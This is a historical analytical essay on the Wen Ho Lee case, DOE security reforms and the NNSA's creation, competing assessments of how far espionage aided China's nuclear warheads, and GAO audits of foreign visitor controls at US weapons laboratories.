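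The panel's best evidence was DOE's response to Presidential Decision Directive 61, a February 1998 order from Clinton that required the department to strengthen its counterintelligence. Officials argued over which laboratories the order covered, and some said it would not work. They accepted lie-detector tests only after Clinton's national security adviser and the director of the CIA intervened. The laboratories did not receive a plan for carrying out the order until March 1999.

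The panel proposed moving the weapons work into an agency with clear lines of authority, either partly independent within DOE or fully independent of it. It said that NASA and the Pentagon's research agency had combined good science with respectable security, and called the contrast with DOE "a controlled experiment of a sort." The argument was weak because those agencies did different work and faced different spies, and an agency can look secure because nobody has discovered its leaks.

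The W88 case was also a doubtful reason to reorganize DOE, since Rudman's panel accepted that the information might have come from outside the department. DOE's clearest failure was its poor inquiry, which had misled the FBI about what was lost. The panel recommended abolishing Trulock's former office, but it recognized that reorganizing offices would not be enough, because security depended mainly on how people at the laboratories behaved each day.

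### A new agency inside DOE

Congress chose the more limited of the panel's options. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson at first opposed a separate agency, which he said would become a "fiefdom," but in July 1999 he accepted one that remained under his control. The defense bill that Congress passed in September created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within DOE. Richardson would direct the agency's administrator but not its staff.

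Clinton signed the bill on October 5 and then told Richardson to run the new agency until further notice. In January 2000 Richardson proposed letting some officials, including those in charge of counterintelligence, hold posts in both DOE and the NNSA. A special panel of the House Armed Services Committee objected that this would break the law, since Congress had created the agency to separate the weapons work from the rest of DOE. One Democratic member thought the law might be unworkable.

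The NNSA opened on March 1, 2000. Three months later, Los Alamos disclosed that two computer hard drives containing nuclear secrets had disappeared and then turned up. Rudman said the incident showed how little DOE had done to carry out his panel's recommendations, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

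## What did Wen Ho Lee do, and why did the case against him fail?

The government charged Wen Ho Lee with copying weapons simulation codes to an open computer network and portable tapes. It never charged him with espionage, including giving China information about the W88 warhead. Investigators learned of the copying only in March 1999, when they searched his office as part of the W88 inquiry. Many people therefore took the copying as proof that he had leaked the W88 information, although the evidence in the two matters was separate. Lee did copy the files, but prosecutors could not show that he had done it to harm the United States.

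### The codes and the tapes

Lee had worked at Los Alamos since 1978. He belonged to X Division, which designed weapons, and specialized in hydrodynamics, the study of how fluids move. He helped develop the codes that simulate a thermonuclear explosion. Designers check such codes against data from past nuclear tests.

A simulation needs several kinds of file. The source code contains the physics of either a warhead's fission stage or its second stage. Data files give the properties of materials at very high pressures and temperatures. An input deck, which prosecutors called an "electronic blueprint," describes the shape and materials of a particular device. According to a government filing quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), Lee took all the laboratory's significant design codes, the data files needed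 to run them, and several input decks for actual bombs.

In 1993 and 1994 Lee assembled the files into 19 collections on the laboratory's secure network and moved them to the open one. He then copied 17 of the collections to nine portable tapes, according to Specter's *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000). He made these copies on a computer outside X Division, in the Theoretical (T) Division, which did unclassified research. In 1997, while the FBI was investigating him over the W88, he copied current codes directly to a tenth tape. Altogether he put more than 800 megabytes on tape, equivalent to over 400,000 pages.

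A monitoring program flagged Lee's computer activity in 1993 and again in 1997, but nobody told the FBI until April 1999. The open network was accessible from the Internet, although Lee said that three levels of passwords protected his files. In 1994 someone at the University of California at Los Angeles repeatedly logged in with his password. His daughter, a student there, testified that she had done so to play Dungeons and Dragons. Officials reportedly found no sign that an outsider had opened the codes on the network, but this did not establish what had happened to the tapes.

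### Were the files classified?

When Lee copied the files, they were labeled "Protect as Restricted Data," or PARD. The laboratories used this label for large volumes of unsorted computer output that might contain a little classified data. After Los Alamos fired him, the government classified the files as Secret or Confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service. His lawyers revealed the change in April 2000 and called the indictment "deceptive" for describing the files as if they had always been marked that way.

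Any weapons data in the files was already secret by law as Restricted Data, so the change of label does not mean the contents were harmless. The label is more relevant to what Lee thought he was doing, because it indicated that the files needed less protection than documents marked Secret. But he wrote in his 2001 book that making the tapes outside X Division's secure area had been a security violation.

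### From lie detector to indictment

During a lie-detector test that DOE gave him on December 23, 1998, Lee disclosed that two Chinese weapons scientists had come to his hotel room in China in 1988 and asked about the detonation of a warhead. He said he told them he did not know the answer, and that he kept quiet about the visit because he feared getting into trouble. The approach resembled the one Peter Lee had described, but nobody has shown that Wen Ho Lee answered the question.

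The examiners told Lee that he had passed his first polygraph test. The Senate Judiciary Committee considers this a mistake that nearly ended the FBI's investigation, but prosecutors conceded in court a year later that he had passed. The FBI gave him a second test on February 10, 1999, which he failed. Because the government could not settle on the result of the first test, neither test was a good guide to whether he was a spy.

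From mid-January Lee had been deleting large numbers of files, and he continued after failing the FBI's test.

In early March The New York Times reported that China had miniaturized its bombs with secrets stolen from an American laboratory. On March 7 FBI agents questioned Lee without a lawyer present. According to an account cited by the Congressional Research Service, they threatened him with electrocution and demanded that he sign a confession to espionage. He refused. Los Alamos fired him the next day, and the Associated Press published his name.

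Agents searched Lee's home in April and found a notebook with instructions for copying the files to tape. In June the chief federal prosecutor in New Mexico, John Kelly, told Lee's lawyer that he would not bring the most serious espionage charge. By September Lee was apparently no longer a suspect in the W88 leak, but the government did not announce this.

On December 10, 1999, a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. Thirty-nine were under the Atomic Energy Act and carried a maximum sentence of life in prison. The other 20, under the espionage laws, accused him of unlawfully obtaining and keeping defense information. For the Atomic Energy Act counts, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country, and Kelly had warned Washington in May that intent would be hard to prove.

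### Nine months in jail

At a bail hearing on December 13, Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos, testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands. Seven of the ten tapes were missing. Lee's lawyers had said in June that he copied only unclassified data. When prosecutors showed that he had copied classified data, the lawyers said any such tapes had been destroyed. The government argued that Lee might tell a foreign service where the tapes were with a phrase as innocent as "Uncle Wen says hello."

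Judge James Parker refused bail on December 30, mainly because the tapes were missing and no one had explained how Lee had destroyed them. Parker was also troubled by the conditions of Lee's detention and urged the government to ease them. Lee was in solitary confinement and could see his family for one hour a week while an FBI agent listened, and at first they had to speak English. He wore chains on his hands, waist and legs whenever he left his cell, even to exercise until July.

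The Justice Department replied that the jail chained every prisoner in segregation this way. A local sheriff reported in March that Lee had told him the staff were treating him very well. But the government had chosen to put Lee in segregation, and the Senate Judiciary Committee concluded that the government had never shown why this was necessary.

The government had been much less cautious before his arrest. A Los Alamos scientist told the FBI in April 1999 that the files were the "crown jewels" of the American program, yet the Bureau did not seek electronic surveillance of Lee before December. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2000), a member of the House said he knew of nothing that had been done in those months to stop Lee from fleeing or handing over the tapes. Lee would have had plenty of time to pass them on if he had wanted to.

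### How the case weakened

The case weakened considerably at a hearing in August 2000. Robert Messemer, the FBI's lead agent, had testified the previous December that Lee got to use a colleague's computer by pretending he wanted to download a résumé. Messemer now admitted that Lee had said he wanted to download some files, and called his earlier testimony an honest mistake. He had also overstated the evidence that Lee had sent letters seeking other jobs. The false résumé story had been especially damaging because Judge Parker cited it as a sign of Lee's deceptiveness when denying Lee bail.

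Experts also disagreed about the value of the files. John Richter, a veteran weapons designer, testified that 99 percent of the information was unclassified and that its loss would not harm national security. He thought the most valuable secrets were the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, also disputed the government's description of the files. The defense pointed out that information at this level of classification could be sent by registered mail.

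Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, disagreed with them. He testified that Lee had placed the supporting files directly behind each code, so a recipient would need little further instruction to run it. In October Richter retracted part of his testimony, telling a Senate hearing that his 99 percent figure applied to the codes and not to the data on materials. He still thought that losing the tapes would be "marginally harmful, at worst." In 1995 he had been the first to suggest that China might have W88 information, and he told a reporter that helping to free Lee was "a payback."

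Robinson's side had the better argument about whether the files were sensitive, but their sensitivity did not justify the claim about the strategic balance. Younger had said that a recipient would need someone who knew how to use the codes. Much of that skill is tacit, and the defense said that even the user manuals were not on the tapes.

Prosecutors also might have had to discuss the codes in public. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, the government may replace secret evidence with an unclassified summary if the judge finds the summary fair. On August 1 Parker ruled that the defense could use evidence of flaws in the codes and compare the input decks with a real blueprint, because both were relevant to Lee's intent. He gave the government two weeks to propose substitutes. Attorney General Janet Reno had promised before the indictment to drop the case if a judge required full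 disclosure of the data, so Lee's lawyers had good reason to seek it.

Parker separately ordered the government to give him documents on whether it had singled out Lee for prosecution because of his ancestry. On August 24 he ruled that Lee should be released on bail under strict conditions. An appeals court suspended the release shortly before it was due on September 1.

### The plea and the apology

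By September 10 the two sides had agreed on a plea, but the next day Lee disclosed that he had copied some or all of the tapes, and the lawyers had to revise the agreement to cover the copies. On September 13 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the government dropped the other 58.

The *Factual Basis for Plea of Dr. Wen Ho Lee* (2000) covered a single file on one tape, which Lee admitted keeping outside X Division's secure area though he knew he was not allowed to. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served and released him. The sentencing guidelines would otherwise have suggested 37 to 41 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). Lee swore that he had never let anyone else have the tapes and agreed to ten days of questioning under oath.

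ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* quotes Parker's apology for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held Lee. Parker said that officials had led him astray in December and had "embarrassed our entire nation." He noted that on the morning of the indictment Lee's lawyer had offered a lie-detector test about the tapes, though the prosecutor replied that the defense later withdrew the offer. But Parker also told Lee that he had committed a serious crime, that his 278 days in custody were not an unjust punishment, and that a jury might have convicted him.

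Reno and Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, told a Senate hearing that a trial would have ended in conviction on all counts, according to The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Their claim is hard to believe for the 39 counts under the Atomic Energy Act, because the evidence of intent was only circumstantial. A conviction for keeping the tapes was much more likely, since Lee did not dispute making them.

### Why did Lee make the tapes?

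Lee said the tapes were backups that would let him rebuild his codes if the laboratory changed its computer system, as it had before, or if the system crashed. He had given the files obvious names and labeled his notebook "How to Download Files," which would have been careless for a spy. Robinson's observation about the arrangement of the files also fits this explanation, since a backup is useful only if the codes will run.

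Prosecutors suggested in July 2000 that Lee might have been looking for work. They named eight places he might have meant to help, including China, Taiwan, Switzerland and Australia. In 1993, when he feared losing his post, he had allegedly considered applying for jobs in all of them except China. A man in that position might have wanted to take his work with him without intending to spy. Lee denied that this was his reason.

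In 1994 an FBI source quoted a leading Chinese weapons scientist as saying that Lee "came to Beijing and helped us a lot." The source said the help concerned fluid dynamics codes, which are important in weapons design but also have other uses. The remark was a good reason to investigate Lee, but it does not prove that he gave anyone classified information.

Lee's explanation leaves much unexplained. An employee who wanted a backup could have asked for one inside the secure area. His lawyers' first account of the tapes was false, and he did not mention the copies until the plea was almost final. He said he had thrown the tapes away in January 1999, but FBI agents who searched a New Mexico landfill in late 2000 reportedly could not find them. The deletions are easier to explain, because anyone who had broken the rules and was under investigation might have panicked. The evidence establishes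 deliberate mishandling, but it does not establish that a foreign state received the tapes or that Lee destroyed every copy.

### Ethnicity and publicity

Lee's lawyers argued that the government had prosecuted him because he was ethnic Chinese. They cited Robert Vrooman's charge of racial bias and the FBI's application to search Lee's home, which stated that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targeted ethnic Chinese living abroad.

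The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the charge, distinguishing between whom China approached and who was likely to agree. It also noted that Vrooman could not cite a document to support his claim, and that DOE had disciplined him for leaving Lee's access in place. These are fair criticisms of Vrooman, but the distinction does less to defend the FBI. By citing China's preference in whom it approached in an application to search Lee's home, the Bureau made his ancestry part of its case for suspecting him.

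The treatment of John Deutch made the complaint more persuasive. Deutch, a former CIA director, had kept highly classified files on home computers connected to the Internet. The Justice Department declined to prosecute him in April 1999 and reopened the matter only after people began comparing his case with Lee's. President Clinton pardoned him in January 2001. The cases differed, since Deutch had not made portable copies of weapons codes, but he too had deleted files, and he did not go to jail.

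Lee's copying justified some charge, whatever part his ancestry played in the suspicion of him. It is less clear why prosecutors sought life imprisonment. Parker had ordered the government to produce documents that might have shown why, but Lee pleaded guilty shortly before they were due and gave up his right to see them.

Publicity also made it harder for officials to treat the case as a security violation. By the time investigators learned of the tapes, newspapers had been reporting for weeks on one of the worst spy cases in years, and members of Congress were accusing the administration of playing it down. In 2001 The New York Times reviewed its own reporting and concluded that investigators had built a grander case from "fragmentary, often ambiguous evidence."

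Lee and his wife sued DOE, the Justice Department and the FBI in December 1999 for leaking private information about them to the press. They settled in June 2006. The government paid $895,000 for legal costs and taxes, and five news organizations, whose reporters had refused to name their sources, contributed $750,000.

The case also hurt the laboratories' standing with Asian American scientists. In 2000 the Association for Asian American Studies and Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education urged Asian Americans not to apply for jobs there. The presidents of the national academies of science, engineering and medicine wrote to Reno that Lee appeared to be "a victim of unjust treatment." It is hard to establish how many people stayed away because of the case, since some scientists may have had other reasons to look for work elsewhere. DOE was introducing lie-detector tests for about 800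 employees at the time, and Congress had restricted visits from countries such as China.

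## How much did espionage help China's warheads?

Nobody has shown that Wen Ho Lee's tapes reached China, so the case that espionage improved Chinese warheads rests on other leaks, above all the information about the W88 warhead. In 1999 a congressional committee, the intelligence agencies and a group of scholars each assessed how much China had gained, and they disagreed about both the facts and how much anyone could know.

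### The judgments of 1999

In a Top Secret report finished in January 1999, the House Select Committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads, and that the theft had helped it build and test modern warheads of its own. The committee also claimed that China now had design information "on a par with our own." Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved the report unanimously, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*, and a declassified version of nearly 900 pages followed on May 25.

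The committee had recommended a damage assessment, an official judgment of what China had obtained and how useful it was. The CIA's director, George Tenet, gave the job to Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, whose team included weapons designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. According to Tenet's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (CIA, 1999), Walpole told the team to distinguish between what it knew, what it did not know, what it could not know, what it judged from evidence and what it speculated.

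Walpole's team found that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of future weapons by letting designers concentrate on promising approaches. But the team did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, according to *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* in Arms Control Today. It thought China had more likely used American information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

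Six outside experts led by David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the assessment and agreed with it. They added in the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) that China still had "major gaps" in its weapons program. The Congressional Research Service reported that some people had wanted an outside review in case critics accused the Clinton administration of softening the findings to protect its China policy.

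In December 1999, a Stanford University research center published *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique of the committee's findings. In its section on nuclear weapons, Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised three presidents, argued that the committee had offered little public evidence and had greatly exaggerated the military importance of any loss.

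| Author | What China took | How China used it | How sure the author was |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee | Classified information on seven warheads | To build and test modern warheads | Certain of the thefts, less so of the time saved |
| Intelligence agencies | At least basic design information on several modern reentry vehicles, including the W88's | Probably to guide its own designs | Confident of espionage, unable to measure its share of China's progress |
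| Panofsky | Possibly some classified W88 information | Possibly to improve its own designs, though nobody had shown this | Doubtful about the extent of the theft, confident that it did little military harm |

The House Select Committee and the intelligence agencies were closer than the phrase "on a par" suggests. The committee acknowledged that China would struggle to build an exact replica of the W88, and argued only that it could use stolen information to make small warheads. It also admitted that judging how much the losses had sped up China's program was "complicated because so much is unknown," according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. Yet elsewhere the committee wrote that spying had saved China "years of effort," a claim that is hard to reconcile with that admission.

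John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, called the "on a par" claim "a reach." In Arms Control Today's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he partly blamed haste for statements that would "not stand scrutiny." The committee had written, for example, that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds. Panofsky found that Democratic leaders in Congress had decided not to make the report an election issue. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that every member agreed with every claim.

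China rejected the whole accusation. In its official rebuttal, reproduced in FAS's *Sensational Lies* (1999), it called the neutron-bomb charge a "groundless, vicious slander" and credited its own scientists. The rebuttal does little to settle the matter, because a government accused of spying would probably deny it even if it were guilty.

### Was the committee's evidence too secret to publish?

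Panofsky pointed out that the committee had given details about only two of the seven warheads, the W88 and the W70. Even for the W88, it relied mainly on the walk-in's document. He also asked how much of the compromised information was not already in print. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private advocacy group, had published reference books full of data on American weapons.

The committee's best defense is that its evidence was classified. Michael May, a former director of Livermore who edited the Stanford critique, conceded that the unreleased parts of the report might contain some of the missing justification. This is a good reason to take seriously the committee's claim that thefts took place, because its members had read intelligence that Panofsky had not cited and could not publish. It is a much weaker reason to accept the claim that China's design information equaled America's,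 because Walpole's team also had access to highly classified intelligence, as well as help from weapons designers, and reached a more cautious conclusion.

In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, Panofsky called the claim of parity "ludicrous." He noted that China had about 450 weapons to America's 10,000 and had carried out only 5 percent as many nuclear tests. The number of weapons has little to do with what designers know, but the number of tests matters a good deal because designers learn from tests which of their calculations are wrong.

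Panofsky's own argument about testing was weaker. He thought China could not use stolen information to field a new type of warhead without nuclear tests, which it had promised to stop when it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. That would limit the value of anything stolen afterwards. But the walk-in's document reportedly dated from 1988, and China went on testing until July 1996, so its designers had up to eight years to try out what they had learned.

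He also dismissed the W88 as old technology because American designers had developed it about thirty years earlier. But its age would not have made it less useful to a country that had nothing like it.

Part of Panofsky's argument was about whether China's gains harmed the United States, which is a different question. He thought smaller warheads would mainly help China make its missiles mobile, which would give it less reason to fire early in a crisis. He may have been right, but espionage could have helped China a great deal even if it did the United States little harm.

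### Why China would not have copied the W88

Even a complete set of W88 blueprints might not have led China to build the warhead. In *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long worked with the American weapons program, explained that American designers gave the W88 a slim reentry vehicle so that it could hit missile silos accurately. He argued that China, which planned to retaliate against cities, did not need such accuracy, and that adopting the same shape would have made its designers' work harder. China would also have had to reproduce the electronics and other non-nuclear parts, which might have been more difficult than reproducing the nuclear ones.

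Garwin was equally skeptical about the value of stolen simulation codes, because designers have to adjust such codes to fit the results of real tests. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and China 45. Harold Agnew, who had directed Los Alamos when it tested the basic W88 design, wrote that no country would stockpile a weapon based on another country's codes. Chinese designers could also learn from published work on astrophysics and laser fusion, which had greatly improved this kind of simulation since the 1970s.

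These are good reasons to doubt that China copied the W88, but neither the committee nor Walpole's team had said that it did. China could have benefited simply from learning which approaches the Americans had found worth pursuing, as Kurchatov had with the graphite reactor. Because China's designers had only 45 tests, information that let them skip one would have been especially useful.

### What visitors and Chinese sources add

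Danny Stillman, who ran technical intelligence at Los Alamos, saw more of the Chinese program than almost any other American. In 1989 he looked after five Chinese visitors at a physics conference in Albuquerque, who turned out to be leading weapons scientists. He received ten invitations to secret Chinese weapons sites between 1990 and 2001, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. The invitations evidently came from the visitors or their colleagues, in return for his hospitality.

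Thomas Reed, Stillman's co-author, drew on these visits for *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (2008), which attributed China's rapid entry into the nuclear club to "intellectual rigor, technical sophistication, hard work, and intelligence gathering." China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and a thermonuclear one within three years, long before the suspected leaks from Livermore and Los Alamos. Its scientists could evidently solve hard problems early on, but that does not establish how they solved later ones.

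Stillman's account has limits as evidence. His hosts could choose what to show him. FAS's *China's Nuclear Weapons* (2008) reported that the CIA also objected to about 15 percent of his manuscript as classified, and that a court agreed. Some specialists disputed other claims in Reed's article.

Chinese biographies and memoirs give more detail on what the designers did and when. *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015) uses them to reconstruct the neutron-bomb program. In 1977, as the Chinese press followed the controversy over the American neutron bomb, a senior general, Zhang Aiping, signaled that China was interested. Some weapons scientists objected that the project would distract them from making warheads smaller, which they considered more important. When their superiors insisted, they combined the two efforts because both depended on some of the same principles.

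China carried out five tests related to the neutron bomb between 1982 and 1984. The last, on December 19, 1984, showed that the principles worked. Testing then stopped for 30 months, during a Soviet moratorium and a change of leadership in which General Zhang lost influence. China tested a complete neutron bomb on September 29, 1988, but apparently never deployed it.

The committee dated the suspected theft of W70 information to the late 1970s, just as China's neutron-bomb program was beginning, so American information could have influenced the program from the start. China still needed about ten years and several tests to produce a neutron bomb. Politics caused some of the delay, but China would probably have finished sooner if it had stolen a design that was ready to build.

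The suspected leak of W88 information probably came after China's breakthrough of December 1984. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that date the leak to between 1984 and 1988. American information could still have helped China with the smaller warheads it developed in the 1990s, but its designers would already have solved part of the problem.

Peter Lee gave his briefing in Beijing three weeks after the successful test, so it also came too late to contribute to the breakthrough. But one of his listeners, Yu Min, was then leading the theoretical work on both the neutron bomb and smaller warheads, and was the person best placed to use the information. Lee's account of American experiments and simulations might have helped Yu's group interpret its results or plan later tests.

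Ray warns that the Chinese biographies began to appear in 2000, soon after the Cox Report. They all emphasize self-reliance, and none mentions foreign designs. A scientist writing in China at that time could hardly have admitted to using stolen secrets, so the omission is not good evidence that nobody did. The biographies' dates for the tests are more reliable, because foreign governments monitored the explosions.

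The most detailed history so far is *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* by Hui Zhang (2025), a physicist who trained in Beijing and works at Harvard. He used Chinese sources that researchers had not previously analyzed, and found that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than many experts had thought. Tong Zhao (2026) praises him in a review of the book, *The Bomb is Back*, for working out the purpose of each of 46 Chinese tests, one more than Garwin had counted.

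Hui Zhang largely denies that China benefited significantly from espionage, according to Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official who disagrees with him. China's long series of tests with identifiable purposes suggests that it did much of the work itself. But the Soviet Union also did a great deal of its own work while using stolen information, and Chinese sources are likely to leave out any help from spies.

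### What does a similar warhead prove?

Schneider (2026), in *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, draws the opposite conclusion from Hui Zhang's evidence. He thinks that of two small warheads China developed by 1996, one could be a Chinese version of the W88 and the other a version of the W76, an older American submarine warhead. Hui Zhang also compares the two Chinese warheads with these American ones, though he judges both Chinese designs somewhat less efficient. They therefore disagree mainly about why the warheads are similar.

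Designers in different countries work with the same physics, can read the same open literature, and face similar limits on the size and weight of a missile's warhead. Competent designers may therefore reach similar solutions, particularly if they can test them. Schneider relies mostly on how the warheads perform, which is a weak basis for comparison because different designs can perform alike.

A simple calculation shows how much such a resemblance should count. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that China did or did not base a warhead on stolen information. The resemblance then changes the odds by this ratio:

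*chance of the resemblance if China used stolen information ÷ chance of the resemblance if it did not*

If similar performance were 90 percent likely with theft and 60 percent likely without it, the ratio would be 1.5, and someone who started out 50 percent sure of theft should become only 60 percent sure. An odd feature with no technical purpose would be much stronger evidence. If its chances were 50 percent with theft and 1 percent without, the same person should become about 98 percent sure. These figures are invented, but they show why a copied mistake is better evidence than similar performance.

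Schneider adds that Chinese warheads based on American designs might not be exact copies, because China would have adapted them to its own needs. This is reasonable, and Walpole's team thought much the same. But it makes his theory hard to test, because no comparison of the finished warheads could count against it if similarities are treated as evidence of theft and differences as adaptation.

Chinese design records would be much better evidence. They could show whether designers changed their approach soon after American information arrived or had already chosen the same approach as the Americans. A classified American figure in a Chinese calculation would show that someone had used the information. Abandoned designs and failed tests would suggest that the Chinese had worked independently, although designers with partial information might fail too.

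### Why nobody can say how many years China saved

Walpole's team found that China's progress came from several sources besides espionage, including its own research, contact with foreign scientists, published and declassified information, and leaks to the press. It concluded that nobody could determine how much each had contributed. To estimate how much time espionage saved China, historians would have to determine those contributions and then work out how quickly China would have advanced without the stolen information.

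Historians have not been able to measure precisely how much time espionage saved even the Soviet Union, although they can read Kurchatov's own reviews of the stolen reports. No comparable Chinese records are public, so the Cox Committee's claim that espionage saved China "years of effort" is a guess, as would be any claim that it saved no time at all. The intelligence agencies' judgment that espionage "probably accelerated" China's weapons development is about the strongest claim the published evidence supports.

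Any time China saved on design may also have done little to speed up its deployment of a new weapon. According to Schneider's summary of Hui Zhang's book, China tested the warhead for its DF-31 mobile missile in 1992, but Panofsky dates the missile's first test to 1999. China could not deploy the warhead until the missile was ready, much as the Soviet Union could not use its bomb design until it had plutonium, so a later warhead might have delayed deployment very little.

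But the Chinese designers were also working against a possible test ban. In 1986 they warned their leaders that the United States and the Soviet Union might agree to one, and they won approval to speed up their own testing. If American information saved them even a few tests, it may have allowed them to prove a design that would otherwise have been unfinished when China stopped testing in July 1996. An estimate of the years saved by espionage would not capture the benefit of having that usable warhead.

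The deadline may have been less final than it seemed in 1999. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Schneider argues that such tests would let China use stolen information to keep developing designs. If the accusation is right, Panofsky relied too heavily on the test ban as a safeguard, but we still would not know whether the designers were testing American ideas or their own.

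## Did foreign visitors and laboratory exchanges leak secrets?

In 1999 the intelligence agencies listed contact with foreign scientists among the sources of China's progress. Some of this contact took place at the weapons laboratories, which received about 7,000 visits by foreigners for unclassified work in 1996. Auditors found that the laboratories had admitted people with suspected links to foreign intelligence, and that employees had accidentally revealed classified information to foreign visitors. But no publicly known espionage case involves a Chinese visitor stealing a weapons secret at the laboratories.

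### How a visit works

A visit starts when a laboratory employee asks permission to host a foreign scientist they want to work with. DOE keeps a list of sensitive countries, which in the 1990s included China and Russia. Under its 1992 rules, the laboratory had to send DOE the names of visitors from these countries, and DOE could ask the FBI and the CIA to search their files, which would show only what the agencies already knew. DOE rarely refused a visitor over a bad result. Instead, it used the result to decide whether to require closer escorts, shorten the visit or restrict which buildings the visitor could enter and which subjects they could discuss.

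A separate review covered the subject of the visit. DOE had a list of unclassified subjects that could help a weapons program, and headquarters had to approve any visit that involved a listed subject, whatever the visitor's nationality.

On site, foreign visitors wear distinctive badges, and their hosts are responsible for their activities. Anyone can enter the open areas, such as cafeterias and museums. Most foreign visitors in the 1990s worked in controlled areas, which held valuable equipment and sensitive but unclassified information. Only 5 to 10 percent entered the guarded areas where staff did classified work, and those visitors needed an escort at all times.

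The 1992 rules defined a visit as a stay of up to 30 days and an assignment as a longer stay, normally up to two years, in which the foreigner took part in research. Some assignees were employees of the laboratory. Someone who works beside the staff for two years has far more chance to learn things, and to form friendships that an intelligence service can exploit, than someone who gives a lecture and leaves. A scientist who uses a laboratory's computers or instruments from abroad never enters the site, so badges and escorts offer no protection and security depends on what the scientist's account can access.

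DOE's laboratories, which numbered about 30 in 1997, received an estimated 20,000 or more foreign visits in 1996. Only three of them are weapons laboratories.

### The audit of 1988

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined controls on foreign visitors in *Major Weaknesses in Foreign Visitor Controls at Weapons Laboratories* (1988). Between January 1986 and September 1987, 897 people from communist and other sensitive countries visited the three laboratories, and the auditors reviewed the files of 818 of them.

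DOE's rules required background checks on 176 of the visitors from communist countries, but DOE had the results for only six before the visitors arrived. For other sensitive countries, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, the rules required checks on only 77 of 637 visitors, and DOE had 14 of the results in time. The intelligence agencies caused some of the delay by taking more than six months to answer. But the DOE office that oversaw Los Alamos and Sandia had never requested 138 of the 143 checks missing at those laboratories.

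DOE had also compiled a list of foreign organizations suspected of nuclear weapons work, to help the Commerce Department review exports. It had not given the list to its own field offices, which did not know it existed. Sixty-five of the visitors came from organizations on the list.

The review of subjects barely worked. The laboratories had identified one visit in the sample as involving a sensitive subject, and GAO found at least 37 more. Eleven Chinese visitors, for example, had discussed inertial confinement fusion at Livermore. This field includes the laser fusion research that Peter Lee had disclosed in Beijing. Another 14 visits concerned weapons-related subjects that DOE had left off its list, such as special cameras used in nuclear tests.

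DOE officials replied that background checks were never foolproof. They said they treated every foreigner as a possible risk and relied mainly on security plans written before each visit and reports written by the hosts afterwards. But the laboratories had produced only 89 of 248 required security plans and about a quarter of the required reports.

Refusing a visitor did not always prevent contact with laboratory staff. DOE turned away one man who, according to a federal official, was obtaining sensitive American information, but he met laboratory staff off-site. He also got into another federal facility and, with his host's help, watched his program run on a supercomputer.

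### The audit of 1997

Nine years later, GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Controls Over Foreign Visitors to Weapons Laboratories* (1997) found many of the same faults. Background checking had become worse because DOE decided in 1994 to exempt Los Alamos and Sandia from most checks, which cost money and had a backlog that was forcing some visitors to cancel. Livermore did not request an exemption.

| Laboratory | Share of visits checked | Checks obtained | Visits from sensitive countries, 1994–1996 |
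|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 44% | 700 | 1,602 |
| Los Alamos | 5% | 139 | 2,714 |
| Sandia | 5% | 53 | 1,156 |
| All three | 16% | 892 | 5,472 |

DOE checked 199 of 1,464 visitors from China, according to Government Executive (1997). Most of these checks were on visitors to Livermore, where DOE checked 39 percent of Chinese visitors, compared with 2 percent at Los Alamos and 1 percent at Sandia.

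At least 13 people with suspected connections to foreign intelligence entered Los Alamos or Sandia without a background check. GAO could not confirm that any of them had compromised security. Checks would probably not have kept them out, because DOE rarely refused anyone, but would have let the department take precautions.

About 4 percent of the checks DOE obtained turned up derogatory information. If the same share applied to the 4,580 visits without a check, about 180 would have involved someone with such information on file. This estimate is rough because DOE did not choose whom to check at random and already had recent results for some of the other visitors.

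Hosts still decided for themselves whether a subject was sensitive. The laboratories identified 72 sensitive visits between January 1994 and July 1996. GAO examined the records of 167 other visits and found many that DOE should probably have reviewed. In one, a British citizen came to Livermore to work on three-dimensional simulations of implosions. In another, Russians worked with Los Alamos on detecting secret nuclear tests.

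Laboratory managers objected that most inertial confinement fusion research was unclassified and that scientists worldwide published on it. DOE's export control officials answered that how sensitive a subject is depends on what the visitor's country already knows and wants, which a host cannot judge. The officials had the better argument, because the Soviet project had shown how useful it could be even for scientists who understood the physics to learn which of several known methods worked. But the officials relied on the host to describe the visit's subject, so their expertise did not help when the host saw nothing to report.

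The auditors also found that laboratory employees had inadvertently revealed classified information to foreigners, some from sensitive countries, at unclassified workshops and conferences. One department sent a newsletter containing classified information to 24 people without clearances, including 11 foreign visitors. At one laboratory, six boxes marked "sensitive material" stood in a hallway that visitors could use.

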